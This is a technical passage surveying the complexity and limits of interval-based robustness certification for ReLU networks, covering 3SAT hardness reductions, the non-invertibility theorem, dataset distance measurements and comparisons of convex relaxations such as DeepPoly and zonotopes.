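Each variable Xᵢ becomes a network input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and its negation becomes 1 − xᵢ. The rest of the network consists of three kinds of steps, or gadgets, applied in turn:

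| Gadget | Its input z | Value when z is low | Value when z is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | one literal | −0.2 to −0.1 for z ≤ 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 for z ≥ 0.7 |
| t₂ | the sum of t₁ over the three literals of a clause | at most −1 for z ≤ 0 | 1/(2k) to 1/k for z ≥ 0.1 |
| t₃ | the sum of t₂ over all clauses | below 1/2 − δ for z ≤ 0 | above 1/2 + δ for z ≥ 0.5 |

Any squashable activation can supply these steps once it is stretched and shifted. With ReLUs and two clauses, one can use

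- t₁(z) = −0.1 + R(6z − 3.6) − R(6z − 4.2),
- t₂(z) = −1 + R(15z) − R(15z − 1.5),
- t₃(z) = R(2z) − R(2z − 1).

Three inputs show how the example network behaves:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Inputs to t₂ for the two clauses | Outputs of t₂ | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.3 and 0.9 | −1 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 and −0.3 | −1 and −1 | 0 |

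The assignment in the first row satisfies both clauses. The assignment in the second row makes every literal in the first clause false, and the resulting −1 outweighs the positive value of the second clause.

Suppose the network's input is any assignment that satisfies the formula, written as zeros and ones. Each clause has at least one true literal, so its sum is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. Each t₂ then returns at least 1/(2k), so the k clauses add up to at least 1/2, and the output is above 1/2 + δ.

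The converse has to cover fractional inputs too, since the maximum is over the whole cube. If the output exceeds 1/2 − δ at some point, the clause values there have a positive sum. No clause can have a value of −1 or less, because the other k − 1 clauses contribute at most 1/k each, which adds up to less than 1. So every clause has a positive sum of literals, and at least one of its literals is above 0.6. Rounding every input of at least 0.6 up to 1 and every other input down to 0 makes each such literal true, so the rounded point satisfies every clause. A literal xᵢ above 0.6 rounds to 1, and if 1 − xᵢ is above 0.6, then xᵢ is below 0.4 and rounds to 0, which makes the negated literal true.

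This argument relies on the threshold being above 1/2. If literals counted as true at 0.4 or above, an input of 0.5 would make both Xᵢ and ¬Xᵢ true, and the network could reach a high value on a formula with no solution.

The maximum is therefore above 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 − δ if it is not. An estimate b within δ of the maximum is then above 1/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so comparing b with 1/2 decides satisfiability. The network has 4k + 1 gadgets, or 8k + 2 ReLUs, so it is quick to write down. If the last step is a sigmoid, a moderate weight is enough even for δ = 0.49, as in t₃(z) = σ(19(z − 1/4)).

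With the ReLU gadgets, the network's maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and the network is 0 everywhere if it is not, so the gap is as wide as possible. Running IBP on the formula network itself does not distinguish the two cases, because every literal, negated or not, has the interval [0, 1] on the unit cube, and IBP therefore returns the same output interval for every formula with k clauses. In the two-clause example, even exact bounds on each gadget would give [−0.3, 1.5] for each sum of literals, [−1, 0.5] for each t₂, [−2, 1] for their sum and [0, 1] for the output. The interval from IBP is wider still, because IBP bounds the two ReLUs in each gadget separately. On a δ-interval approximation of the same function, IBP would have to return an upper bound of at most δ whenever the formula has no solution.

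### The same argument for tautologies

For coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues swap AND and OR, so each clause joins three literals with AND and the formula joins its clauses with OR. A gadget t₄ maps a false literal to a value between −0.6 and −0.5 and a true one to a value between 0.1 and 0.2, so one false literal makes the sum for its clause negative. A gadget t₅ then maps the sum for a true clause to at least 1 and the sum for a false clause to a small negative number, so a single true clause outweighs all the false ones. The last gadget is t₃ again. The network's minimum is at least 1/2 + δ if the formula is a tautology and below 1/2 − δ if it isn't.

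The threshold for a literal now lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so an input of 0.5 makes both Xᵢ and ¬Xᵢ count as true. Fractional inputs therefore cannot make a tautology look false.

A shorter proof needs no new gadgets. If N is the network for a 3SAT formula, then the minimum of 1 − N is at least 1/2 + δ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-hard.

### What "Δ₂-intermediate" means

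Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the difficulty of range approximation for networks that are quick to evaluate and have inputs of finite precision. They call the problem Δ₂-intermediate, meaning that it is in the class Δ₂ and at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP. The paper defines Δ₂ as the overlap of Σ₂ and Π₂, two classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy begins with NP and coNP and adds quantifiers at each level. Σ₂ contains problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y a quickly checkable condition holds", and Π₂ contains those that begin with "for every x there is a y".

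The proof of membership writes out what it means for [a, b] to be the exact range of N₀:

there are x and y such that for every z, N₀(x) = a, N₀(y) = b and a ≤ N₀(z) ≤ b.

The condition on z does not involve x or y, so the order of the quantifiers does not matter and the statement can be written in either form.

Textbooks usually define Δ₂ as the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. This class is contained in the intersection of Σ₂ and Π₂, and may be smaller than it. The result also holds under this definition, because the statement above splits into an NP part, that the network attains a and b, and a coNP part, that it never leaves [a, b], and two oracle calls are enough to check both.

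An oracle also makes it easy to find the range, not just check it. One can find the maximum by binary search, asking whether some input gives an output of at least 1/2, then at least 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. For δ = 0.01, six questions are enough for the maximum and six for the minimum.

The paper's abstract says that range approximation is strictly harder than NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems that are also in NP) if coNP is not contained in NP. This is right about certificates, because some answers would then have no short proofs, but it is misleading about running time. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability could replace the oracle, so range approximation has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP.

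### Earlier hardness results

Verification was already known to be hard. As Wang and colleagues recount, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that falsifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, also by a reduction from 3SAT. Falsifying a network means finding an input that, together with its output, satisfies given linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every input and y > 0.5 for the output. The formula network above extends this hardness result to every squashable activation.

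Wang and colleagues present their theorem as the first to classify a verification task rather than a search for errors. The distinction is small, because a property holds exactly when it cannot be falsified, so NP-hardness of falsification is equivalent to coNP-hardness of verification. Their theorem adds a gap between the two cases, which rules out a fast estimate of the maximum output to within 0.1. The hardness of deciding whether an output exceeds 0.5 would not rule this out by itself. A 2018 result by Weng and colleagues also concerned approximation, but of a different quantity, the size of the smallest l1 perturbation that changes a ReLU network's prediction.

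### What a fast construction would imply

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can turn every network N₀ into a δ-interval approximation of it, for any fixed δ below 1/2. With such a method, one could decide in polynomial time whether any 3SAT formula is satisfiable, by applying the method to the formula's network and running IBP once on the unit cube. If P ≠ NP, then, any construction either takes more than polynomial time on some networks or produces networks too large to evaluate in polynomial time.

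Baader and colleagues concluded that if training fails to turn a network n′ into an equally accurate, certifiable network n, the cause is either capacity or the optimiser. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time optimiser, however well designed, fails at this conversion for some n′.

Construction can be hard for reasons other than the size of n. For the unit cube alone, clipping the output of N₀ to [l, u] is enough, as discussed earlier for single boxes, but finding l and u is difficult.

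### A conditional lower bound on size

When one network must work for every box, its size is also an obstacle. Applying Wang and colleagues' encoding to all formulas at once leads to a lower bound on size, though they do not prove one themselves.

With n variables there are M = 8·n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible clauses on three different variables. One ReLU network U can contain all of them, with a switch input sⱼ for each clause j and 1 − sⱼ as the clause's fourth literal. Setting sⱼ = 0 makes this literal true, so the clause is satisfied whatever the variables are, while sⱼ = 1 makes it false, so at least one of the original three literals must be true. The ReLU version of t₁ still works with four literals, because one true literal and three false ones add up to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and four false ones add up to −0.4. For 50 variables there are 156,800 clauses, and U has about 630,000 ReLUs.

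Every 3SAT formula φ on these variables has its own box, in which the switches are fixed at the zeros and ones that select its clauses and the variables range over [0, 1]. The maximum of U on this box is 1 if φ is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. If N is a δ-interval approximation of U with δ < 1/2, the upper end of its interval output is within δ of the true maximum on every box, so one run of IBP on N decides whether φ is satisfiable. The same N works for every formula with n variables.

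If N had polynomially many neurons and weights with polynomially many bits, its interval computation would be a polynomial-size circuit for satisfiability. This would place NP inside P/poly, the class of problems that have a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, even if the circuits are hard to find. Complexity theorists consider that unlikely, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The condition on the weights is necessary because one weight with exponentially many digits could store a table of all the answers.

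So if NP is not contained in P/poly, there are functions that a small ReLU network computes exactly, but whose interval approximations need more than polynomially many neurons or extremely long weights. Unlike the pyramids, these functions need only a small network to match their values at single points, so the extra size comes entirely from requiring tight intervals. The bound is asymptotic, so it does not give a minimum size for any particular number of variables, such as 50.

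### Networks with few inputs

The 3SAT encoding uses one input per variable, so it leaves open whether the problem is easy for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for ReLU networks in terms of the number of inputs d and the depth.

Their algorithm finds the exact maximum by listing the regions on which the network is linear. Each of the n neurons in the first hidden layer switches between zero and active along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ regions. The second hidden layer divides each of these regions in the same way, and so on. A network with ℓ layers, the last of which is the linear output, therefore has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Because the network is linear on each region, linear programming finds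 the maximum there in polynomial time.

The total time is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has at most about 10⁸ regions, but with 784 inputs the same formula gives a bound of 10³¹³⁶. The interval construction is also feasible in low dimension. If d, ℓ, the tolerance and the steepness of the network are fixed, the number of grid boxes is bounded, and the algorithm can decide which slices each box belongs to by finding the network's minimum on that box.

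Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues also prove that the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, even with one hidden layer. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), which is substantially faster than exponential time. They reduce from the multicoloured clique problem, in which each node of a graph has one of k colours and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected by an edge.

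The network needs only k inputs, one per colour, because each input can name any node of its colour by a number. The numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which all sums of two members are different. Suppose that the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and a single edge joins 2 and 8. The network adds up three kinds of terms:

- narrow spikes of height 1 where x₁ is 1 or 2,
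- narrow spikes of height 1 where x₂ is 4 or 8,
- a narrow ridge of height 1 along the line x₁ + x₂ = 10, for the edge.

The maximum is 3, at (2, 8). Without the edge there would be no ridge, and the maximum would be 2. No other pair of nodes sums to 10, so the ridge can only represent this edge. For k colours the maximum is K = k + k(k − 1)/2 if a clique exists and at most K − 1 if none does.

This gap of 1 is small compared with K, but one more ReLU can make it the full output range. If f is the clique network, R(f − K + 1) takes values in [0, 1], and its maximum is 1 if there is a clique and 0 otherwise. Range approximation is therefore hard for every δ < 1/2 with only two hidden layers, one fewer than the 3SAT gadgets use. The exponent still has to grow with the number of inputs. By the argument used above for 3SAT, the same applies to any method that turns such networks into interval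 approximations.

Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere is NP-hard even with a single input, if the depth is unlimited. One way to see this is that a deep network can map the interval [0, 1] to a path that visits every corner of an n-dimensional cube. Feeding this path into the network for a 3SAT formula gives a function of one variable with the same maximum as that network.

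Some other questions about ReLU networks are also verification problems. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) considers surjectivity, whether a network's output takes every real value. A network is not surjective exactly when, with its biases removed, its output is either never positive or never negative. Both are properties that a verifier could be used to prove.

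### Finite lists, typical networks and training

The conclusion in Wang and colleagues' abstract, that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even from a robust one, is too strong if the network only has to be provably robust on a given finite list of inputs. If f is robust on the list, perturbation boxes of different classes are disjoint, because a shared point would have two classes. We can then evaluate f at the centre of each box to find its class, and build one indicator network per box, steep enough to fall to zero before it reaches any box of another class. Finally, we add up the indicators of each class and clip the sum at 1. On every box, IBP then returns exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

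For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 12,290 ReLUs per indicator, this takes about 614 million ReLUs, which is large but not astronomical. Following f on all boxes, including unlisted ones, is the hard part.

NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. It means that no fast method can handle every network unless P = NP, but it doesn't show how often hard cases occur. The networks in the proof are built to encode logical formulas. Trained networks may be easier, and complete verifiers settle many queries about them within the time limits of the annual competition.

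The hardness result does not cover training from scratch. The reduction fixes a network N₀ and requires the new network to match its range on the cube. Certified training starts from labelled examples and has no N₀ to match. Many functions fit the same labels, and training may find one whose interval bounds are easy to tighten.

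## What can interval analysis never certify?

IBP cannot determine the sign of the output of Mirman and colleagues' small example network on any of the boxes [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. It loses precision at the second linear layer, where its boxes for two of the input intervals overlap even though the network's actual values do not.

Another network for the same task might have tighter bounds, as with the two formulas for the ramp. But no network can succeed on all of these boxes, because neighbouring boxes share an endpoint. A continuous function that changes sign from one box to the next must be 0 at −1 and at 1, so its true range on [−1, 1] contains 0. A fairer test uses slightly smaller boxes, on which the function keeps one sign. Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network, of any size and shape, fails this test too.

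### Complete certification

The three points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −1, 1 and −1. Their perturbation boxes touch at radius 1, which is half the distance between neighbours. A network is completely certified on these points if IBP proves the right class for all three at every radius below 1.

It is easy to come close. For a number s ≥ 1, let

N(x) = 1 − s·R(x − 1 + 1/s) − s·R(−x − 1 + 1/s).

This network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs. Its output is positive between −1 and 1, zero at both ends, and negative outside, so it classifies the three points robustly at every radius below 1. IBP certifies the outer points at all of these radii, but the middle point only at some. On [−r, r], each ReLU has an upper bound of r − 1 + 1/s once r exceeds 1 − 1/s. IBP subtracts both upper bounds at once, so its lower bound on the output is 2s(1 − r) − 1, which is positive only for r < 1 − 1/(2s).

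| s | The network is robust for radii below | IBP certifies it for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 |

A larger s narrows the gap but never closes it. The impossibility theorem shows that no other ReLU network closes it either.

### The non-invertibility theorem

Suppose that a ReLU network f has the same value v at two inputs p < q. Mirman and colleagues prove that there are numbers a and b with

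p < a ≤ b < q and v ∈ f#([a, b]).

The result depends on the inequalities p < a and b < q being strict. If the box could include p or q, the theorem would be trivial, since f equals v at both points.

When f has several inputs, any closed and bounded set of points at which f equals v can replace p and q. The theorem then gives a box strictly inside the smallest box around this set, meaning that each side of the inner box contains neither end of the corresponding outer side. If an outer side is a single number, the inner side is that number. The paper needs this convention because an unused neuron is always zero, so the box of hidden values has zero width in that direction.

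The paper calls the theorem "Non-Invertibility Induces Interval Imprecision", but the bounds are imprecise only if f does not take the value v anywhere on [a, b]. For example, IBP can be exact on a constant network, which is non-invertible but has the same value everywhere.

### How the proof works

Mirman and colleagues build networks from a few basic operations, such as copying a number, adding two numbers and applying a ReLU. Their main lemma is about a closed and bounded set X of inputs to such a network f, and a box Y strictly inside the smallest box around the outputs f(X). They prove that some box strictly inside the smallest box around X has an interval output that contains Y.

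They prove it by induction on the number of operations. The important cases are:

- Copying x to (x, x). Both sides of Y lie strictly inside the range of X, and so does the smallest interval that contains both sides. IBP turns this interval into a square that contains Y.
- The ReLU. If some input in X is positive, Y contains only positive numbers, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so Y itself is the required box. If no input is positive, the only output is 0, and the midpoint of the range of X is enough.
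- Addition. If the pairs in X have different sums, one can shrink the ranges of both numbers in proportion until they just produce Y. If all pairs have the same sum v, the centre of the smallest box around them also has the sum v.
- Two networks in sequence. The lemma for the later network gives a box of hidden values, and the lemma for the earlier one gives a box of inputs that produces it.

The theorem is the special case in which f is constant on X. The paper proves it with a second induction, which isn't necessary.

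The network above with s = 10 shows how IBP loses precision. Its two hidden values, R(x − 0.9) and R(−x − 0.9), are (0.1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 0.1) at x = −1, and both pairs give the output 1 − 10·0.1 = 0. Their midpoint, (0.05, 0.05), also gives 0, but no input produces it because at least one of the two ReLUs is always zero. However, the first hidden value is 0.05 at x = 0.95, and the second is 0.05 at x = −0.95. IBP bounds the two values separately, so its box of hidden values for [−0.95, 0.95] contains (0.05, 0.05), and its output interval contains 0. In the table, certification fails at exactly this radius, 0.95.

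### Three points are enough

The three-point impossibility now follows. Suppose IBP completely certifies a ReLU network f on the points −2, 0 and 2. Then f is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. By the theorem, there is a box [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose interval output contains 0. Let r = max(|a|, |b|), so r < 1. The box [−r, r] contains [a, b], so its interval output also contains 0. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point at radius r, which contradicts the assumption.

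This argument would not work with only two points, because the network f(x) = x, which has no hidden layer, is completely certified on the points −1 and 1 with those same labels.

In the plane, the three points need not lie on a line. For example, (0, 0) can have label 1, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) label −1. At radius 1, the box around (0, 0) touches the other two boxes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a completely certified network must be 0 at both points. The theorem then gives a box strictly inside the unit square on which IBP cannot exclude 0, although the network is positive there. The same argument works in any dimension if a point's box touches boxes of the other class at two points that do not share a face.

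The journal version of the paper, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), presents the result as a paradox: every dataset can be classified robustly, but for some simple datasets interval analysis cannot prove it. The abstract omits the condition that the proof must work at every radius up to the point where the boxes touch. Without that condition, the claim is false for the three points, since IBP certifies the network with s = 100 at radius 0.99.

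### Which functions allow exact bounds

The theorem also determines which functions of a single input have a ReLU network with exact interval bounds on every box.

If a continuous function is not monotone, it has a peak or a valley. Suppose it has a peak, and let p and q be the nearest points on either side where the function equals v, a value slightly below the peak. The function is above v between p and q. By the theorem, any ReLU network that computes the function has an interval output containing v on some box strictly between p and q, so the bounds on that box are not exact. The same argument works for a valley.

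Monotone functions do not have this problem. In their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues prove that some finite ReLU network computes any given monotone, piecewise linear function on an interval with exact interval bounds. They build it from ramps that rise from 0 to β between x₀ and x₁:

β − R(β − β/(x₁ − x₀)·R(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU cuts off everything left of x₀, and the outer one cuts off everything above β. IBP is exact on each ramp because x appears only once. It is also exact on a sum of rising ramps, because each has its minimum at the left end of the box and its maximum at the right end.

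A ReLU network can have exact interval bounds for a piecewise linear function of one input only if the function is monotone, which excludes even |x|.

### Why this does not contradict the universal theorem

For any δ > 0, the universal theorem gives a network for |x| whose bounds are within δ of the true range on every box. The non-invertibility theorem excludes only δ = 0. It guarantees that some interval output contains a value outside the true range, but this value can be arbitrarily close to that range.

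For the three points, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- For every radius r < 1, there is a network that IBP certifies at radius r. This is true.
- There is a network that IBP certifies at every radius r < 1. This is false.

The function f(x) = 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly, and its minimum on [−r, r] is 1 − r. Certifying radius r with the universal theorem therefore requires a tolerance δ below 1 − r. With δ = 0.01, the theorem provides a network that IBP certifies at every radius below 0.99, but a radius of 0.999 requires a smaller δ and another network. As r approaches 1, the allowed tolerance shrinks to zero, and no single network meets all of these tolerances.

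This does not always require a larger network. The example above always uses two ReLUs, and only the weight s has to grow. Certifying every radius up to r requires s > 1/(2(1 − r)), so s must exceed 500 for r = 0.999.

The earlier universal approximation results are compatible with the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, because a good network can exist without training finding it. Mirman and colleagues, however, write that these results "even contradict" the gap.

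### One hidden layer

The 2021 version of the paper has another impossibility result, which holds at a fixed radius but only for networks with one hidden layer. It places k points at 2, 4, 6, …, 2k and gives them alternating labels, −1 and 1. The network has to output exactly −1 or 1 at each point, and IBP has to certify its sign on the box of radius α around the point. Mirman and colleagues prove that no one-hidden-layer ReLU network can do this if

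k ≥ ⌈2/α⌉ + 5.

At α = 0.5, this rules out 9 or more points, and at α = 0.1 it rules out 25 or more.

This happens because the imprecision accumulates towards the ends of the row. The output changes by 2 between neighbouring points, which are 2 apart, so its slope reaches at least 1 in size, with alternating signs. Each turn from rising to falling, or back, changes the slope by at least 2, and only the kinks of ReLUs can produce this change. A ReLU that grows to the right stays active at all later points, and one that grows to the left is active at all earlier points. Their slopes mostly cancel in the function itself, but IBP adds up their absolute values, so every turn loosens the bounds at one end of the row or the other.

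A short calculation makes this precise and gives a slightly stronger bound than the paper's:

1. Between the second point and the second-last point there are at least k − 4 turns. The ReLUs with kinks in this stretch therefore have slopes that add up to at least 2(k − 4) in absolute value.
2. Each of these ReLUs is active on the whole of the first box or the whole of the last box. On one of the two boxes, the active slopes must add up to at least k − 4.
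3. That box has length 2α, so these ReLUs alone make the output interval at least 2α(k − 4) wide.
4. If no ReLU has its kink inside the box, the output interval is centred on the network's value at the point, −1 or 1. It avoids 0 only if its width is below 2. A kink inside the box can move the centre away from 0, but it widens the interval by at least twice as much as it moves the centre, so it does not help.

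IBP can therefore certify the network only if α(k − 4) < 1. This rules out 6 or more points at α = 0.5, and 14 or more at α = 0.1.

If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is always enough. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues place a tent over each point, pointing up or down according to its label. Each tent uses three ReLUs and falls to zero at a distance equal to the smallest gap between two points. The sum of the tents has the right sign around each point at every radius up to half that gap. For the alternating points, the sum joins the values −1 and 1 with straight lines. IBP fails on this network because adding the tents requires many large slopes to cancel.

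### When only the sign matters

The requirement that the outputs be exactly −1 or 1 is essential to this bound. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output does not need it, and without it the bound fails. The following one-hidden-layer network has the right sign on all the alternating points:

N(x) = −1 + 2R(x − 2) − 8R(x − 4) + 24R(x − 6) − 72R(x − 8) + …

From the third ReLU onwards, each weight is −3 times the one before, and there is one ReLU per point. At α = 0.25, IBP certifies every point:

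| Point | Label | Output | Interval output at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | [−1, −0.5] |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | [0.5, 3.5] |
| 6 | −1 | −9 | [−11.5, −0.5] |
| 8 | 1 | 27 | [0.5, 35.5] |

The pattern continues for any number of points, and the nearer end of the interval is always 0.5 from 0. But if the outputs must be −1 or 1, the published bound rules out 13 or more points at this radius. The network avoids the bound because its output triples in size from one point to the next, which keeps the interval from reaching 0 as the imprecision grows. At the thirteenth point, the output is −531,441.

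If the outputs at the points may have any size between 1 and V, the calculation above rules out k ≥ V/α + 4. Having only one hidden layer therefore still restricts networks with moderate outputs, but it does not always prevent correct signs.

The 2021 paper announces two fundamental results, the non-invertibility theorem and the one-hidden-layer bound. The abstract of the 2022 version announces only the first.

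A second hidden layer removes the restriction at any fixed radius α < 1, even with outputs of exactly −1 and 1. For each point c with label 1, build a flat-topped bump like the earlier one for three points:

R(1 − s·R(x − c − α) − s·R(c − α − x)), with s = 1/(2 − 2α).

As before, IBP returns [1, 1] on the box around c and [0, 0] on the box around every other point. Doubling the sum of the bumps and subtracting 1 therefore gives the interval output [1, 1] or [−1, −1] on every box. For 25 points at α = 0.1, this takes 12 bumps with three ReLUs each.

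### Do the results explain the accuracy gap?

Mirman and colleagues claim that their results explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy, since "non-trivial datasets can not be classified by interval-provable networks". Whether the general theorem supports this explanation depends on how close together differently labelled images are, because the theorem requires boxes that touch, or at least certification at every radius up to the point where they would touch.

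*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* provides the measurements. Using exact nearest-neighbour search, the paper finds the l-infinity distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. It covers handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes. The boxes of the closest pair touch at half the measured distance:

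| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Radius at which their boxes touch | ε as a share of that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 29% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 6% |

The distances for SVHN leave out three of the 73,257 training examples: two identical images with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Those for Restricted ImageNet leave out three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. No classifier, certified or not, can be right about two identical images with different labels, so these cases have nothing to do with interval analysis.

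Test images are no closer to training images of other classes than training images of different classes are to each other. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 0.812 for MNIST, 0.220 for CIFAR-10, 0.110 for SVHN and 0.224 for Restricted ImageNet.

At the usual radii, the boxes do not touch, so the three-point theorem does not apply to them. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some colour value, and a difference of 17 steps is enough to keep boxes of radius 8/255 apart. By the earlier argument for finite lists of images, there is therefore a ReLU network that classifies every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and that IBP certifies on all of them at this radius. This contradicts the claim that no interval-provable network can classify such a dataset, at least at the radii used in practice.

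SVHN comes closest to the limit, at 66% of the touching radius, but in the three-point example the network with s = 2 is certified for all radii below 75%. This is only an analogy, since images have thousands of coordinates and many neighbours, and such a small weight may not be enough for them.

The measurements cover only the images in these datasets, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that closer pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. Such rare pairs could not explain why certified training fails on a large share of test images.

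The one-hidden-layer bound holds at a fixed radius, so it does not depend on boxes touching. But it concerns equally spaced points on a line with alternating labels, and a second hidden layer is enough to avoid it. The networks used in certified training are much deeper.

The non-invertibility theorem applies to every ReLU network trained on any dataset. If such a network has the same value at two inputs and a different value everywhere between them, IBP is imprecise on some box in that region. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error or the position of the box, which may be nowhere near a natural image. Explaining the accuracy gap would require a stronger result, such as a proof that any network certified on most natural images at radius 8/255 must be extremely large or have extremely large weights.

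Other explanations for the drop in accuracy do not involve interval analysis. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* attributes it to training methods that either leave the network's output too steep around the data or generalise poorly to new images. Another possible cause is the shortage of data discussed earlier with *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Both problems would remain if a complete verifier replaced IBP.

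## Do tighter relaxations or other kinds of neuron remove the limits?

Interval analysis bounds every neuron by two constants, which discards all relations between neurons. Tighter convex relaxations bound a neuron by linear functions of its input, so dependent terms can partly cancel. This allows exact analysis of more functions of one variable, but no relaxation that treats neurons separately can exactly analyze even the simplest functions of several variables. One can also replace the ReLU with a neuron whose output cannot change quickly, and certify the network without propagating bounds.

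### One ReLU under five relaxations

Let y = R(x) for x in [−1, 1]. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph of this function with a convex region that contains it:

- The interval relaxation uses the rectangle between y = 0 and y = 1.
- The zonotope relaxation uses two parallel lines with slope 1/2.
- DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to the method CROWN, uses the same upper line but a lower line with slope 0 or 1.
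- The triangle relaxation uses both of DeepPoly's lower lines at once. Its region is the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

The last two columns of the table show the bounds these relaxations give for the earlier descending-ramp formulas on [0, 2], where the true range is [0, 1].

| Relaxation | Bounds on y = R(x) for x in [−1, 1] | Area | 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1) | R(1 − R(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
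| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 2 | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Zonotope | x/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 | [−1/2, 1] | [−1/2, 1] |
| DeepPoly, slope 0 | 0 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| DeepPoly, slope 1 | x ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Triangle | max(0, x) ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

For example, in the sum, R(x) equals x on [0, 2], and the upper line for R(x − 1) is x/2. The total is therefore at most 1 − x + x/2, which never exceeds 1.

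*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes all these methods in one framework, where they differ mainly in the lines they choose. The "barrier" in the title is the triangle, because no convex relaxation that handles each ReLU separately can be tighter.

### Does the universal theorem carry over?

Both founding papers state that the interval theorem extends to more precise relaxations. Baader and colleagues (2019) write that it applies directly to these, and cite CROWN and DeepPoly as examples. Wang and colleagues say it holds for zonotopes and forms of polyhedra, because these are strictly more precise than intervals.

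This premise is false for zonotopes and DeepPoly. IBP is exact on the one-neuron network R(x), so this network is a δ-interval approximation of max(0, x) for every δ. But on [−1, 1] the zonotope bounds are [−1/2, 1], which is too wide for any δ below 1/2, and DeepPoly with slope 1 gives [−1, 1].

The cause is the sloped lower line, which falls below zero at the left end of the input interval. For an unstable ReLU, y = 0 is the only straight lower line that never falls below zero. DeepPoly and CROWN usually choose slope 1 when the input interval extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. According to *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), this adaptive choice is why CROWN gives looser bounds than IBP on networks trained with IBP. The paper shows that CROWN is guaranteed to give tighter bounds than IBP if CROWN's lines are tighter than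 IBP's constant lines over the whole input interval. The adaptive choice has no such guarantee, but it usually gives tighter bounds in practice.

Few relaxations are guaranteed to be tighter than IBP. Among the relaxations that *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) compares, only HBox, a hybrid of boxes and zonotopes, is tighter in every case.

The universal theorem also holds for any sound analysis whose output interval always lies inside N#(B). The right inclusion is then immediate, and the left one follows from soundness, as it did for IBP. DeepPoly with slope 0 and the triangle relaxation both meet this condition. For any other relaxation, one can also run IBP, which takes little extra computation, and intersect the two output intervals. The intersection is sound because both intervals contain every output of the network.

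The training method CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), takes a weighted average of an IBP bound and a CROWN-style bound. An average of two valid lower bounds is valid, but it can be looser than the IBP bound alone. Taking the larger of the two lower bounds instead gives a valid bound that is never looser than IBP's.

If DeepPoly uses slope 1 everywhere, changing the network also works. Baader and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, replace each R(x) with x + R(−x), which is the same function. The slope-1 rule gives R(−x) ≥ −x, so the sum is at least 0, which is the slope-0 bound. This does not help with the adaptive rule, which uses the opposite slope for R(−x) and so gives the original lower bound again.

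A tighter relaxation does not make the networks easier to construct. Wang and colleagues point out that their hardness result holds for every abstract domain. For instance, linear programming computes triangle bounds in polynomial time, so a fast method for converting any network into an equivalent one with nearly exact triangle bounds would also solve 3SAT quickly.

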